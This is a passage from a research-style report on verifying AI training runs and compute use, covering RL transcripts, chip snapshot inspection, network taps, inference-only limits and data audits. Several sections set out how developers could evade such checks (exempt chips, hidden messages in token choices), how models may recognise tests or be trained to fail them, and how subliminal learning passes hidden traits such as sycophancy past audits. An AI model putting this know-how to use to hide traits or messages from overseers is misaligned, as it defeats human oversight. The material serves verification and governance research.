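Asynchronous training widens the gap because some machines keep generating outputs while others update the weights, so the outputs come from an older version of the model. In INTELLECT-2, the weights that generated an answer were at least two rounds old. The ratio can then reflect both a software difference and a real change in the weights. Developers handle this differently. Jaghouar and colleagues took the old probability from the weights at the start of the optimization step, while *Towards Reliable Local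 Security Agents* corrects for the difference between the training and generation probabilities. The transcript therefore has to identify which weights generated each output and which supplied the old probability.

Sometimes even a single output comes from more than one version of the model's weights. *RollVerify* (2026) describes a system that stops generating once it has enough finished answers, saves the unfinished ones, and resumes them after updating the weights. To check such an output, a verifier would need to know at which token the weights changed.

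Timing also determines which outputs enter which batch. A faster machine or network connection can get an output into an earlier update. Grail's trainer draws from a store of outputs that spans several six-minute windows, preferring recent outputs and discarding old ones. A log can record these selections, but a verifier can't recompute the network delays behind them, so a dishonest developer could blame delays for leaving out outputs it didn't want.

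A verifier could ask developers to alternate between generating outputs and training on them, which would avoid much of this trouble but leave expensive chips idle. Apart from verification, developers have little reason to agree. In tests on a smaller model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training on outputs up to four steps old did not slow the improvement in rewards.

### Has anyone checked a whole run?

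INTELLECT-2 comes closest to a verified reinforcement learning run at a useful scale. Volunteers around the world generated the answers on their own computers, and the organizers used TOPLOC to check a random sample. The volunteers' software had to choose problems with a fixed formula so that nobody could pick easy ones. To detect answers written by a model that needs less computing power, the organizers looked for unusually many tokens to which the real model assigned low probability. Recording TOPLOC's fingerprints slowed generation by about 1 percent, and checks usually finished within a minute.

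But the organizers checked only the volunteers' work, and trusted the training machines because they ran those themselves. A regulator would need to check the organizers, because they would be the prover. The only published check on rewards is that the values fall within set limits, so a volunteer who reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer might have passed. The servers that distributed the weights kept only the last five versions, so a later audit would need a separate archive.

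There is very little other evidence. No published experiment appears to have replayed a complete reinforcement learning run and tested whether forged transcripts pass, and no one appears to have proved such a run in zero knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that existing proofs would take about six weeks for one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, and one proof over the finished text might take much less time.

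A verifier could still build a partial check from existing methods. It would pick rounds at random, test the outputs against the recorded weights and seeds, rerun the reward code, and replay the update. Checking finished texts in one pass instead of regenerating them would help a great deal, since generation in INTELLECT-2 took about 4.5 times as much computation as training.

The replay would need a very tight tolerance. A single step changes only about 1 percent of the weights when they are stored in 16-bit form, so a verifier comparing 16-bit copies would find about 99 percent agreement even if the step never happened. The verifier should compare the higher-precision weights and measure the error relative to how far they moved, as Choi and colleagues do for ordinary training. Nobody has yet reported how well honest replays of reinforcement learning do on such a test.

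### Where did the base model come from?

A valid transcript of fine-tuning shows how the starting model was changed, but not how it was originally trained. For example, INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open model that was built on Qwen 2.5 and had already been through reinforcement learning. Even a perfect record of INTELLECT-2's own training would leave both earlier stages unverified, and most of the model's knowledge, and possibly a backdoor, could come from them.

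A forger who joins two training runs together creates the same gap, but here the developer discloses it. Jia and colleagues close the gap by requiring a chain of earlier proofs, which a developer that builds on someone else's open model usually can't supply. Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning, such as those of Akgül and colleagues and *VeriLoRA* (2025), can link the final weights to the starting weights, but they don't show how the starting weights were produced.

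Fine-tuning runs are also short. Miahi and Belilovsky's main experiments lasted 400 steps, which would give only four segments with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Sampling works poorly with so few segments, but a verifier could often replay all four, whereas replaying the entire original training of a large model would be infeasible. Full replay is probably better than sampling for fine-tuning on a fixed dataset.

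Memorization tests are a weaker substitute here because they work less well at small learning rates, and reinforcement learning typically uses rates 100 to 1,000 times smaller than initial training does.

Without a transcript, an auditor can look for traces of particular prompts by comparing the released model with its base model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) does this and notes that prompts the base model already handles well leave only weak traces. This happens in GRPO because the advantages are all zero when every answer to a problem is correct. An auditor might therefore find evidence that a developer trained on problems that were hard for the base model, but the absence of a trace wouldn't rule out training on easy ones.

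### Training data written by another model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on text written by a "teacher" model. The student's transcript can list every text and pass every replay, but much of what the student learns comes from the teacher's training, which the transcript doesn't cover.

Distillation could let a developer get around rules about training data. Suppose a developer is forbidden to train a model on a collection of cyber-exploits. It could secretly train a teacher model on the collection, have the teacher write ordinary-looking programming lessons that contain the same techniques, and train the declared student model on those lessons. An exact search of the student's training data would not find the banned files.

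To close the gap, a verifier would need the teacher's weights, prompts and sampling seeds to confirm that the teacher generated the texts. It would also need the training transcripts of the teacher and of any models that had supplied data to the teacher. A developer that bought its data from a competitor's online service would have neither the teacher's weights nor its transcript.

Another model can shape the training data without writing any of it. Before their run began, Jaghouar and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself a distilled model, to remove problems that were too easy or too hard. A transcript that listed only the remaining problems would not show the model's influence, so it should also include the rejected problems and the filter's results.

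Tracing every such link back to random weights is impractical, especially since ordinary web pages now contain text written by many models. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as the share of the training data that one model may write or select before the developer must also account for that model's training.

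## Can a verifier check the compute used and find training that was never declared?

A training transcript implies a figure for training compute, because the size of the model and the amount of data largely determine how much arithmetic the training took. For a language model that uses all its weights for every token, the usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the gradient takes about four more. The GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues had 124 million weights and 8.8 billion tokens, so it took about $6.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at $10^{15}$ operations per second would need less than two hours for that.

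The estimate leaves out the compute attention layers use to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. It is too high for fine-tuning that freezes most of the weights, and for mixture-of-experts models unless $N$ counts only the weights used for each token. Reinforcement learning needs a separate count of the compute used to generate answers, including the discarded ones.

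The formula also counts only the arithmetic that training requires. Developers often recompute intermediate results to save memory, repeat steps after a crash and run trials before the main run, so their chips do more work than the transcript implies. A rule about compute has to specify which of these operations count.

Existing laws rely on the developer's own figure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used in training and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. A developer whose model reaches the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations must also notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning, but doesn't require them to publish the number. *Zero knowledge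 verification for frontier AI training is possible* points out that regulators rely on self-reporting to enforce compute thresholds because they have no technical way to verify training.

A verifier with an accurate transcript could check the compute declared for that run, but not whether there were other runs. Suppose a developer declares a run of $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations and then secretly trains a second model on the same chips. Every segment of the first run will still replay correctly, because nothing in it depends on the second. To rule out a second run, the verifier needs to know how many chips the developer has and what those chips were running the rest of the time.

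*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks: that the declared work is described accurately, that it follows the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A developer only has to get past the weakest of these checks.

### Looking for undeclared runs in the chips' memory

Shavit proposes taking snapshots of a model's weights during training. Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers divide the weights into pieces called shards, and each chip holds an up-to-date shard throughout the run. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its low-level control software) briefly stops the work, copies the shard to the developer's storage and hashes it. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that no other software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that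 the verifier trusts. The timing must be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

The developer reports these hashes, along with a hashed transcript of the run that produced each snapshot. A shard contains millions or billions of values, so an unrelated run would practically never produce the same shard. The verifier uses replay and other transcript checks to test whether the declared training would have produced that shard. A genuine transcript will reveal any violation of the rules, and the checks should expose a false one. The developer needs a transcript for every snapshot, even from tiny runs, because the verifier can't tell from a single shard how large the run was.

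A developer could hide the logs of the chips it used for a forbidden run, so the verifier also inspects a random sample of chips, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. The inspector first checks each chip's serial number to confirm that the developer hasn't secretly resold it, then reads the stored hashes, compares them with the developer's reports, and looks for signs of tampering.

To draw a fair sample, the verifier needs a register of every AI chip and its owner. Shavit thinks this is feasible because few factories can make such chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen worldwide could produce chips at a scale of 14 nanometres or below. An international body would monitor production at these factories and track the chips through packaging and sale. If any went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report resales and losses, and the inspectors would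 use their serial number checks to test whether the register was still correct.

### How many chips must an inspector see?

Suppose a developer has $C$ chips, each capable of $a$ operations per day, and uses some of them for a forbidden run of $H$ operations over $T$ days. If the chips work at full speed, it needs $H/(aT)$ of them. The firmware takes an average of $f$ snapshots per chip per day, so the chance that a chip takes at least one in a monitoring period of $T_m$ days is $1 - e^{-fT_m}$. Each inspection of a random chip therefore finds evidence with probability

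$$q = \left(1 - e^{-fT_m}\right) \times \frac{H}{aTC}$$

To find at least one incriminating chip with probability $p$, the verifier must inspect $s$ chips per period, where

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T} \cdot \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

One of Shavit's examples is a training run of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, his projection for a 280-billion-weight model trained on the compute-optimal amount of data. The developer owns 100,000 H100s, and the verifier wants a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. The chips take one snapshot every ten days on average.

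An H100 can do about $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations in a day, so the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. A random chip has a 0.314 percent chance of being one of them. A chip has a 95 percent chance of taking a snapshot within 30 days, so each inspection has about a 0.298 percent chance of finding evidence. The formula then gives 63 to 64 inspections per 30-day period, or about 771 per year, the figure in Shavit's table. A year's inspections would cover less than 1 percent of the developer's chips.

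The length of the run has little effect on the chance of detection. A developer that finished in 30 days would need about 3,800 chips, and the verifier would need about 758 inspections a year. Using fewer chips for longer makes each inspection less likely to find one of them, but gives the verifier more time to look. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its original length reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 percent.

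The number of inspections depends much more on the size of the run and the stock of chips. With the same 100,000 chips, detecting a run the size of GPT-3 ($3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations) would take about 24,300 inspections a year, while detecting one of $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ operations would take 60. Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, especially if their government told them to. The verifier would then have to treat all the chips in the country, or the world, as one stock.

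Shavit estimates that catching a training run of $10^{25}$ operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The assumed stock may now be too low, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre GPUs in 2023 alone. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the stock.

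### What the guarantee depends on

The formula gives the chance of finding a chip with evidence on it, but the evidence is useful only if the verifier can recognize a false transcript. Shavit's scheme relies on a proof-of-training-transcript protocol for this, and nobody has yet built one with a proven guarantee. If the developer can forge a harmless training history for the snapshot, the verifier will accept it even after inspecting the right chip. The verifier also has only one shard of the weights to compare with the transcript. Shavit's intuition is that forging a transcript for one shard is about as hard as forging one for the full weights, because the developer would also have to invent convincing training histories for the surrounding layers, but he doesn't prove it.

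A snapshot taken before the run passes the permitted limit is not evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least $2H$, or about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in the example, which leaves $H$ operations after the limit in which to catch the violation. To catch runs of half that size, the verifier would need about twice as many inspections.

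The assumption that chips work at full speed is cautious because it minimizes the number of chips the developer needs. If the developer ran its chips at only 40 percent of full speed, it would need 785 of them for a year, and about 308 inspections would be enough.

Exempted chips are a much bigger problem. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish it from AI work. He would therefore exempt some chips from taking snapshots, at least until someone finds a reliable method. He also wants to spare small research and education projects the overhead.

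However, 314 chips are only 0.3 percent of the stock in the example. If the developer can choose a few hundred exempted chips and connect them freely, it can do the whole forbidden run on those chips, and inspecting the others will never find it. Exempting 10 percent of the stock would leave up to $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations a year unmonitored, about 30 times the size of the run. Shavit suggests restricting the connections between exempted chips so that they can't train a large model together, but leaves open how a verifier would confirm afterwards that the restrictions had been followed.

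The chips must also run firmware that has the snapshot function. Shavit proposes that they accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which would sign only versions with that function. The chips would need to block the reinstallation of older versions. They might also have to report each update when it happens, because otherwise a developer could install the monitoring firmware just before an inspection. A manufacturer working with the developer could build in a way to turn the snapshots off.

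The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. One option is to log the compiled program too, so that the verifier can work out where the program stored the weights. Another is to let the chip run only training programs that a trusted server has checked and signed, but this would give the verifier considerable control over everyday work.

Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, and many lacked the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

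### Does the declared work fill the chips' time?

Baker and colleagues suggest that sensors outside the chips, measuring power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, could help account for how the chips are used. The verifier would compare the readings with the declared work. If a developer was secretly training another model, the declared jobs might seem to take too long, the chips might use more power than those jobs needed, or the detailed pattern of power use might not match the jobs.

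Verified records could support the same kind of check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer could account for every workload in its data centres to show that it never trained a model above a compute limit. The developer would prove that no workload contributed to such a run, and that the operations of all the workloads added up to the full capacity of the chips. An operator of climate simulations could also show that its chips had done no AI work in a given month.

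Undeclared training is hard to detect this way because chips rarely do as many operations as they could. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s declares a training run that took 90 days at 35 percent of full speed. If the developer's software could run at 40 percent, it could finish the declared work in seven-eighths of the time and use the rest for something else. At 40 percent, the spare time would be enough for about $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold. Average power use might reveal little, because the chips would have been busy throughout.

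The verifier therefore needs a good independent estimate of how fast the declared job could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, along with designing suitable sensors. Even if the total balances to within 5 percent, 5 percent of a very large data centre's compute is enough for what counted as a frontier training run a few years ago.

A verifier could also try to recognize training from signs such as power use and communication patterns between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that the numerical precision of the calculations is unlikely to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) reliably, because some developers use low precision for training as well as inference. It considers changes to the weights in memory more promising, since training keeps updating them and inference doesn't.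 But a developer could try to hide a training run by splitting it into jobs that seem to come from different customers of a cloud company.

Outward signs are also easy to disguise by trial and error. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a developer could keep modifying a forbidden job until a classifier accepted it. The developer might think this was worth the lost efficiency.

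### Recording everything and recomputing a sample

Another group of proposals would record the data that chips send and receive, then recompute a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes devices called network taps that hash all data entering or leaving a data centre. The verifier gets only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data in case of a later challenge.

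*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how such a system might work. The developer provides a list that matches the hashes to particular jobs, such as a prompt and the model's reply. The verifier picks jobs at random, and the developer loads the original data for them into a sealed environment. The environment checks the data against the hashes, recomputes the jobs, and reports only what both sides agreed to disclose.

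This approach can reveal a secret training run even if the verifier never observed it. A secretly trained model is useful to the developer only if its weights or its answers leave the data centre. If the developer attributes those answers to a declared model, recomputing them with the declared weights should give a different result. The same check would expose weights disguised as ordinary text.

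But a developer can avoid some of this by hiding information in answers that would pass. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and a developer could encode a message in these choices. Fixing the random seed, as in the DiFR method described earlier, would greatly reduce this freedom, though small rounding differences would still leave some.

Sampling also lets a developer run some false jobs with little risk of being caught. If the verifier recomputes one job in 1,000, a developer that runs 1,000 false jobs has a 63 percent chance of being caught, while one that runs 100 has only a 10 percent chance. These odds are acceptable if each job is a short conversation. But if a single job could be a month of training, the developer would need only one false job, and the verifier would almost certainly miss it. The scheme therefore needs a limit on the size of each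 job.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to its upfront cost, because the traffic there is relatively light. Taps between the machines inside are harder to install because they have to handle far more data, and he expects they will need to be introduced gradually. These internal taps would show much more of the training, since the machines exchange gradients over that network.

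Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the AI chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new functions inside the chips would take several years. They think states could verify rules on data centre computing within a few years, and they base this view on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One is that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case monitoring only the largest sites would be inadequate. They also acknowledge many unanswered questions about how much the network devices would cost and how difficult they would be to deploy.

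### Can a data centre be limited to inference?

For some agreements, a verifier may not need to know what each job did if it can rule out training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes compartmentalization, a property that inference jobs have and, it argues, frontier training runs can't have. In a compartmentalized workload, each job starts from the same frozen model and needs only a small input and a limited amount of computation.

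Answering a user fits this description. A prompt of a million tokens takes up a few megabytes, and answering it doesn't change the weights used for the next user. Each training step, however, starts from the weights the previous step produced. For the trillion-weight model described earlier, the weights and running averages come to 12 terabytes, several million times as much as the prompt. A developer that broke a training run into small jobs would have to carry this information from one job to the next, which the limit on inputs would prevent.

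This method could reveal much less than a review of every job, because the verifier would not have to learn what the model was or what anyone asked it. The paper claims that a data centre could not pass the test while doing a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to evade it. Fine-tuning may be harder to exclude. The job in OVIG's tests trained only 25 million weights, and these would take up about 300 megabytes together with Adam's averages. A limit on inputs would have to be much tighter to block a job that small, and could start to interfere with legitimate work on images or video.

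A simpler physical measure is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. In ordinary training, machines exchange gradients at every step, while in inference they mostly send and receive text. At 10 megabytes per second, sending one gradient for a trillion-weight model would take about 28 hours, even at one byte per number.

But developers have found ways to train with much less communication. The machines that trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them to 1/146 of their size at 32-bit precision. With the same compression, an update for a trillion-weight model would take about 46 minutes to send. If 30 steps of computing took five minutes, training would be about ten times slower than without the limit. That would seriously handicap a company racing its competitors, but a state could probably tolerate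 it. Nobody knows whether such heavy compression would work as well for a model of that size.

Earlier proposals based their limits on theoretical calculations. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out to test the idea with experiments on AI accelerators.

Another measure is to erase the machines' memory regularly and reload only approved models, so that training progress can't accumulate. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the memory every few minutes. Its author would be confident that limiting chips to inference would substantially slow training if at least one of three measures were in place: frequent memory wipes, a proof that accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory, or recomputation strict enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of the outgoing capacity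 for hidden messages. The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels.

In an early test of memory wiping, the engineering company Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to provably wipe one rack of machines, and more than 100 terabytes of storage seem to have remained unwiped. Keeping the storage drives outside the racks might cut the time to about 43 minutes, but wiping would still need to be roughly ten times faster to happen every few minutes.

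The most practical trial so far concerns declared models. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used the confidential computing features of existing chips to run safety tests without exposing the model or the tests. The pilot offers useful experience for checking models that a developer has submitted, but no evidence about models the developer hasn't submitted. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies in their plan have yet to be built or stress-tested.

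### Chips outside the system

All these methods apply only to chips that the verifier knows about. The register in Shavit's scheme would help track new chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of them from factory to destruction. Neither method accounts well for chips sold before the tracking began. Consumer graphics cards are another gap. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful ones are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips.

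To find hidden data centres, verifiers would probably have to use more traditional methods. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, supplemented by satellite images. States could start some of these programmes with little preparation. A large secret project needs many skilled people, any of whom might talk, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a loyal and well-paid team would keep quiet.

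Hidden chips also limit how much a verifier gains from greater precision elsewhere. Suppose 1 percent of the world's AI chips are outside the system. Reducing the unexplained work in known data centres from 5 percent to 1 percent would be very worthwhile, but reducing it to 0.01 percent would add almost nothing, because a cheater could use the hidden chips instead.

### Is a compute total enough?

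The working draft on low-trust verification argues that a verifier needs a record of individual jobs. Aggregate figures, such as a model's training compute or the share of a data centre's computation that goes to training, are little help in checking whether a developer followed more detailed rules. The draft's examples include rules that allow only approved models and rules that forbid uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns, either of which a developer could break without changing those figures.

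The argument is clearly right for these rules, because training on permitted texts and training on weapons designs take the same number of operations if the model and the amount of data are the same. It is weaker when the rule itself concerns compute. If an agreement bans training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, a verifier that can show that a developer's chips did fewer than that in total doesn't need to know what the operations were for. A small company or a university might prefer to prove this, since it would disclose almost nothing else. A large developer does far more computation than that, so the verifier has to know how the operations were divided among models, and it can't learn this from a total.

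The share of compute spent on training is a worse measure, because much of modern training consists of inference. In INTELLECT-2, updating the weights took about 18 percent of the computation, and generating answers took the rest. A data centre with a 20 percent limit on training could therefore spend all its compute on reinforcement learning and still comply. A developer could also generate text with a large model in one data centre and train on that text in a smaller, hidden data centre.

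Even with records of individual jobs, a verifier still needs to check total compute, because a developer can provide perfect records of 90 percent of its computation and leave out the rest. The draft includes resource accounting among its defences because the records are complete only if the chips had no time left for anything else.

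## Can a verified transcript show what the training was for?

If every check described so far has succeeded, the transcript is authentic and lists all the data, and the developer's chips had no time for undeclared runs. The verifier then knows what the developer did, but some rules also depend on why. An agreement might allow training "for medical research only", or forbid work to make AI systems better at AI research.

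Whether a verifier can infer the purpose from the transcript depends mostly on how the rule is worded.

### Which rules can a transcript settle?

Shavit lists the properties of a training run that a verifier could determine and base rules on: the total compute, properties of the data (such as whether it contains code for cyber-exploits), settings (such as the fraction of steps that use reinforcement learning), the finished model's benchmark scores, and combinations of these. These properties need very different evidence, although he presents them as a single list.

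A verifier can determine from the transcript alone whether a developer followed rules about computation, such as a compute cap, a ban on reinforcement learning or a requirement to use an approved dataset. Any two verifiers with the same transcript should reach the same answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes another example, a training method called differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. The developer has to shrink large gradients from individual examples and add a declared amount of noise, and a cryptographic proof can show that it did both at every step. The declared limits in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* would enforce some of these rules during the run.

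Checking a rule that caps the finished model's benchmark score requires testing the model as well as verifying the transcript. The transcript identifies the weights, so the developer can't substitute a weaker model for the test. A score above the cap is much stronger evidence of a violation than a score below it is of compliance, because a low score may only mean that the tester failed to bring out the model's full ability. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers it infeasible at present to establish an upper bound on what a model can do, and notes that models are getting better at recognizing tests.

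Shavit suggests letting the tester fine-tune the model on the task first, which makes a skill harder to hide. A developer that had trained its model to fail the test would also probably have needed examples or rewards for failing, and the verifier could look for those in the transcript. Even then, a score has a margin of error. If a model solves 30 percent of 200 tasks, the margin is about six percentage points either way, so the test can't precisely enforce a ceiling of 32 percent.

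For some rules, somebody has to decide what a text is about or what a developer wanted. "Medical research only" is one such rule. Shavit's example of exploit code is another, unless the parties have agreed on a list of banned files. Reuel and colleagues list identifying problematic data and translating governance goals into requirements as open problems, separate from the problem of verifying which data a developer used.

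The same data and code can serve opposite purposes. A model trained on virology papers might help design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus, and the transcript could be identical in both cases.

### Checking a declaration line by line

A hypothetical developer declares, "We fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to repair software, using under $10^{22}$ operations, with no training on AI research tasks." The developer started from a public model and used 100,000 faulty programs with their corrections. Each example has about 2,000 tokens, and the run went through the set three times.

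| Part of the declaration | How the verifier checks it | Confidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | Count the weights in the final checkpoint | Practically certain | Nothing important |
| Fine-tuned from a public model | Compare the hash of the starting weights with that of the public model, then replay the run | Very high | How the public model was trained |
| Under $10^{22}$ operations | Calculate the total from the model's size and the number of tokens | Very high for this run | How much compute went into the public model |
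| To repair software | Read some of the data and test the model before and after training | High that the training improved software repair | Whether the developer also had another use in mind |
| No training on AI research tasks | Read a random sample, run a classifier on all the data, and test the model | Moderate at best | Borderline or disguised tasks, and anything the public model had already learned |

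The compute figure is easy to confirm but is weak evidence of the run's purpose. The run used 600 million tokens, so the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 1/400 of the declared limit. If the public model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, that training took about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, more than eight times the limit. In that case, the declaration is true only if the limit excludes the original training.

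To check the claim about software repair, the verifier can test the first and last checkpoints. If the share of bugs that the model fixes rises from 20 to 45 percent, the training improved that skill. But it would probably also improve the model's general programming ability, including its ability to write code for AI experiments. A higher score on an AI research benchmark therefore wouldn't prove that the developer had broken its word.

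The last claim is the hardest to check because it is about the absence of something. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen examples and finds no AI research tasks, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that such tasks make up less than 1 percent of the data. The data could still contain almost 1,000 of them. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent at the same confidence, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 examples.

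### When does an example count as AI research?

The auditor also needs a definition of an AI research task, because some of the faulty programs may come from software for training neural networks. Repairing one of these is software repair, but it may also be AI research. A bug in a matrix multiplication routine is even harder to classify, because both AI developers and weather forecasters use such routines. Careful readers could disagree about many of these examples.

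Scher expects a similar problem with rules against improvements in training data, because such improvements would be difficult to define and classify. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated text, the models that may produce it, or the subjects that the data may cover. The developer in the example could likewise promise to exclude every file from a fixed list of AI software projects. A verifier could check this promise by comparing hashes, but an AI research task copied from any other project would pass.

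For a large dataset, software has to do most of the labelling, and it makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 examples really are AI research tasks, and a classifier catches 90 percent of such tasks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 90 real cases and 999 harmless ones. Only about one in twelve flagged examples would be a real case, but people could read all 1,089 in a few weeks. With a billion documents, the same classifier would wrongly flag about 10 million, too many for people to read.

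People may not be allowed to read the data, and hashes hide what the data are about. In the network-tap system described earlier, the verifier can't even tell from a hash what type of content it represents, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), offers a partial remedy. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the training connects them. Auditors can later request the result of a function they choose, such as a count of the training examples that a classifier flags.

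But the number of flags may not show whether a dataset contains AI research tasks. In the example, the classifier would flag about 1,000 examples in a clean dataset and 1,089 in the one with 100 AI research tasks. If its actual false-alarm rate were 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would flag 1,100 in the clean dataset. An auditor who saw only the totals would have to know the false-alarm rate for this kind of data very accurately to tell the two datasets apart.

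### Traits that the data do not show

Even perfect labels would describe only the visible content of the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when nothing in that output refers to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

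Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) reports that traits also passed through code and written reasoning, and that the effect depended strongly on how compatible the teacher and student were. The original explanation was that the teacher and student have to start from the same weights, so that imitating the teacher on any subject tends to move the student in the same direction as the teacher's own training did.

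*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a skill passed this way. Madl trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs unrelated to digits. A second network with the same starting weights learned to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. It could then recognize digits far better than chance, although its training data contained no digits. This is a long way from transferring the ability to do AI research, and the language-model experiments mostly concerned preferences and habits.

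Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile in language models. It depended on the size of the small matrices that LoRA trains, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. In one setting, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, compared with 9 percent before training. When tested without the system prompt used in training, it mentioned them in only 13 percent. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

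This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to hide a trait from a verifier, but a developer could try many settings and keep one that worked. A verifier that tested the model with a different system prompt might then miss the trait. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also describes LoRA fine-tuning as the natural starting point for cryptographic proofs of training, so the kind of run that is easiest to prove may also be one in which hidden traits can pass.

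Madl's results for language models are more worrying. He had student models learn from a teacher model that preferred a particular commercial name, and left that name out of the training targets. The students' probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its previous level, because related words carried the preference. An auditor who searched the training targets for the name would not have found it.

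Searching the finished model for unusually likely words could detect this kind of preference. But sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong, passed from teacher to student at about 63 percent of its original strength. Four audits failed to detect it. Madl warns that a clean result from the wrong audit can give false assurance. The student learns differently in his experiments than in those of Nief and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

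Madl suggests guarding against hidden behaviour of this kind by controlling where the training data come from. If the transcript identifies any model that wrote training data, the verifier can test that model for unwanted traits. A rule could also require that model to come from a different family than the model being trained, although Madl found that preferences for single words can pass between models with different starting weights.

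### What people learn from a run

Developers sometimes train a model mainly to test a method, and they may then delete the weights and keep only the result. If the developer in the example used a new optimizer for its software-repair run, it would learn how well the optimizer performed. The declaration would still be accurate, and the finished model might be no better at AI research than before.

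Such experiments can be small. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements in training methods used for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. About half would still have been possible if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2. The published experiments behind the transformer, the design of most current language models, took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations. That is only 1.6 times the compute of the software-repair run, and 1/250 of that run's declared limit.

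Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no computation to test, typically because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Researchers could run a few steps on suitable hardware without training a complete model, so there might be no training transcript to examine. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each method, so his figures leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale.

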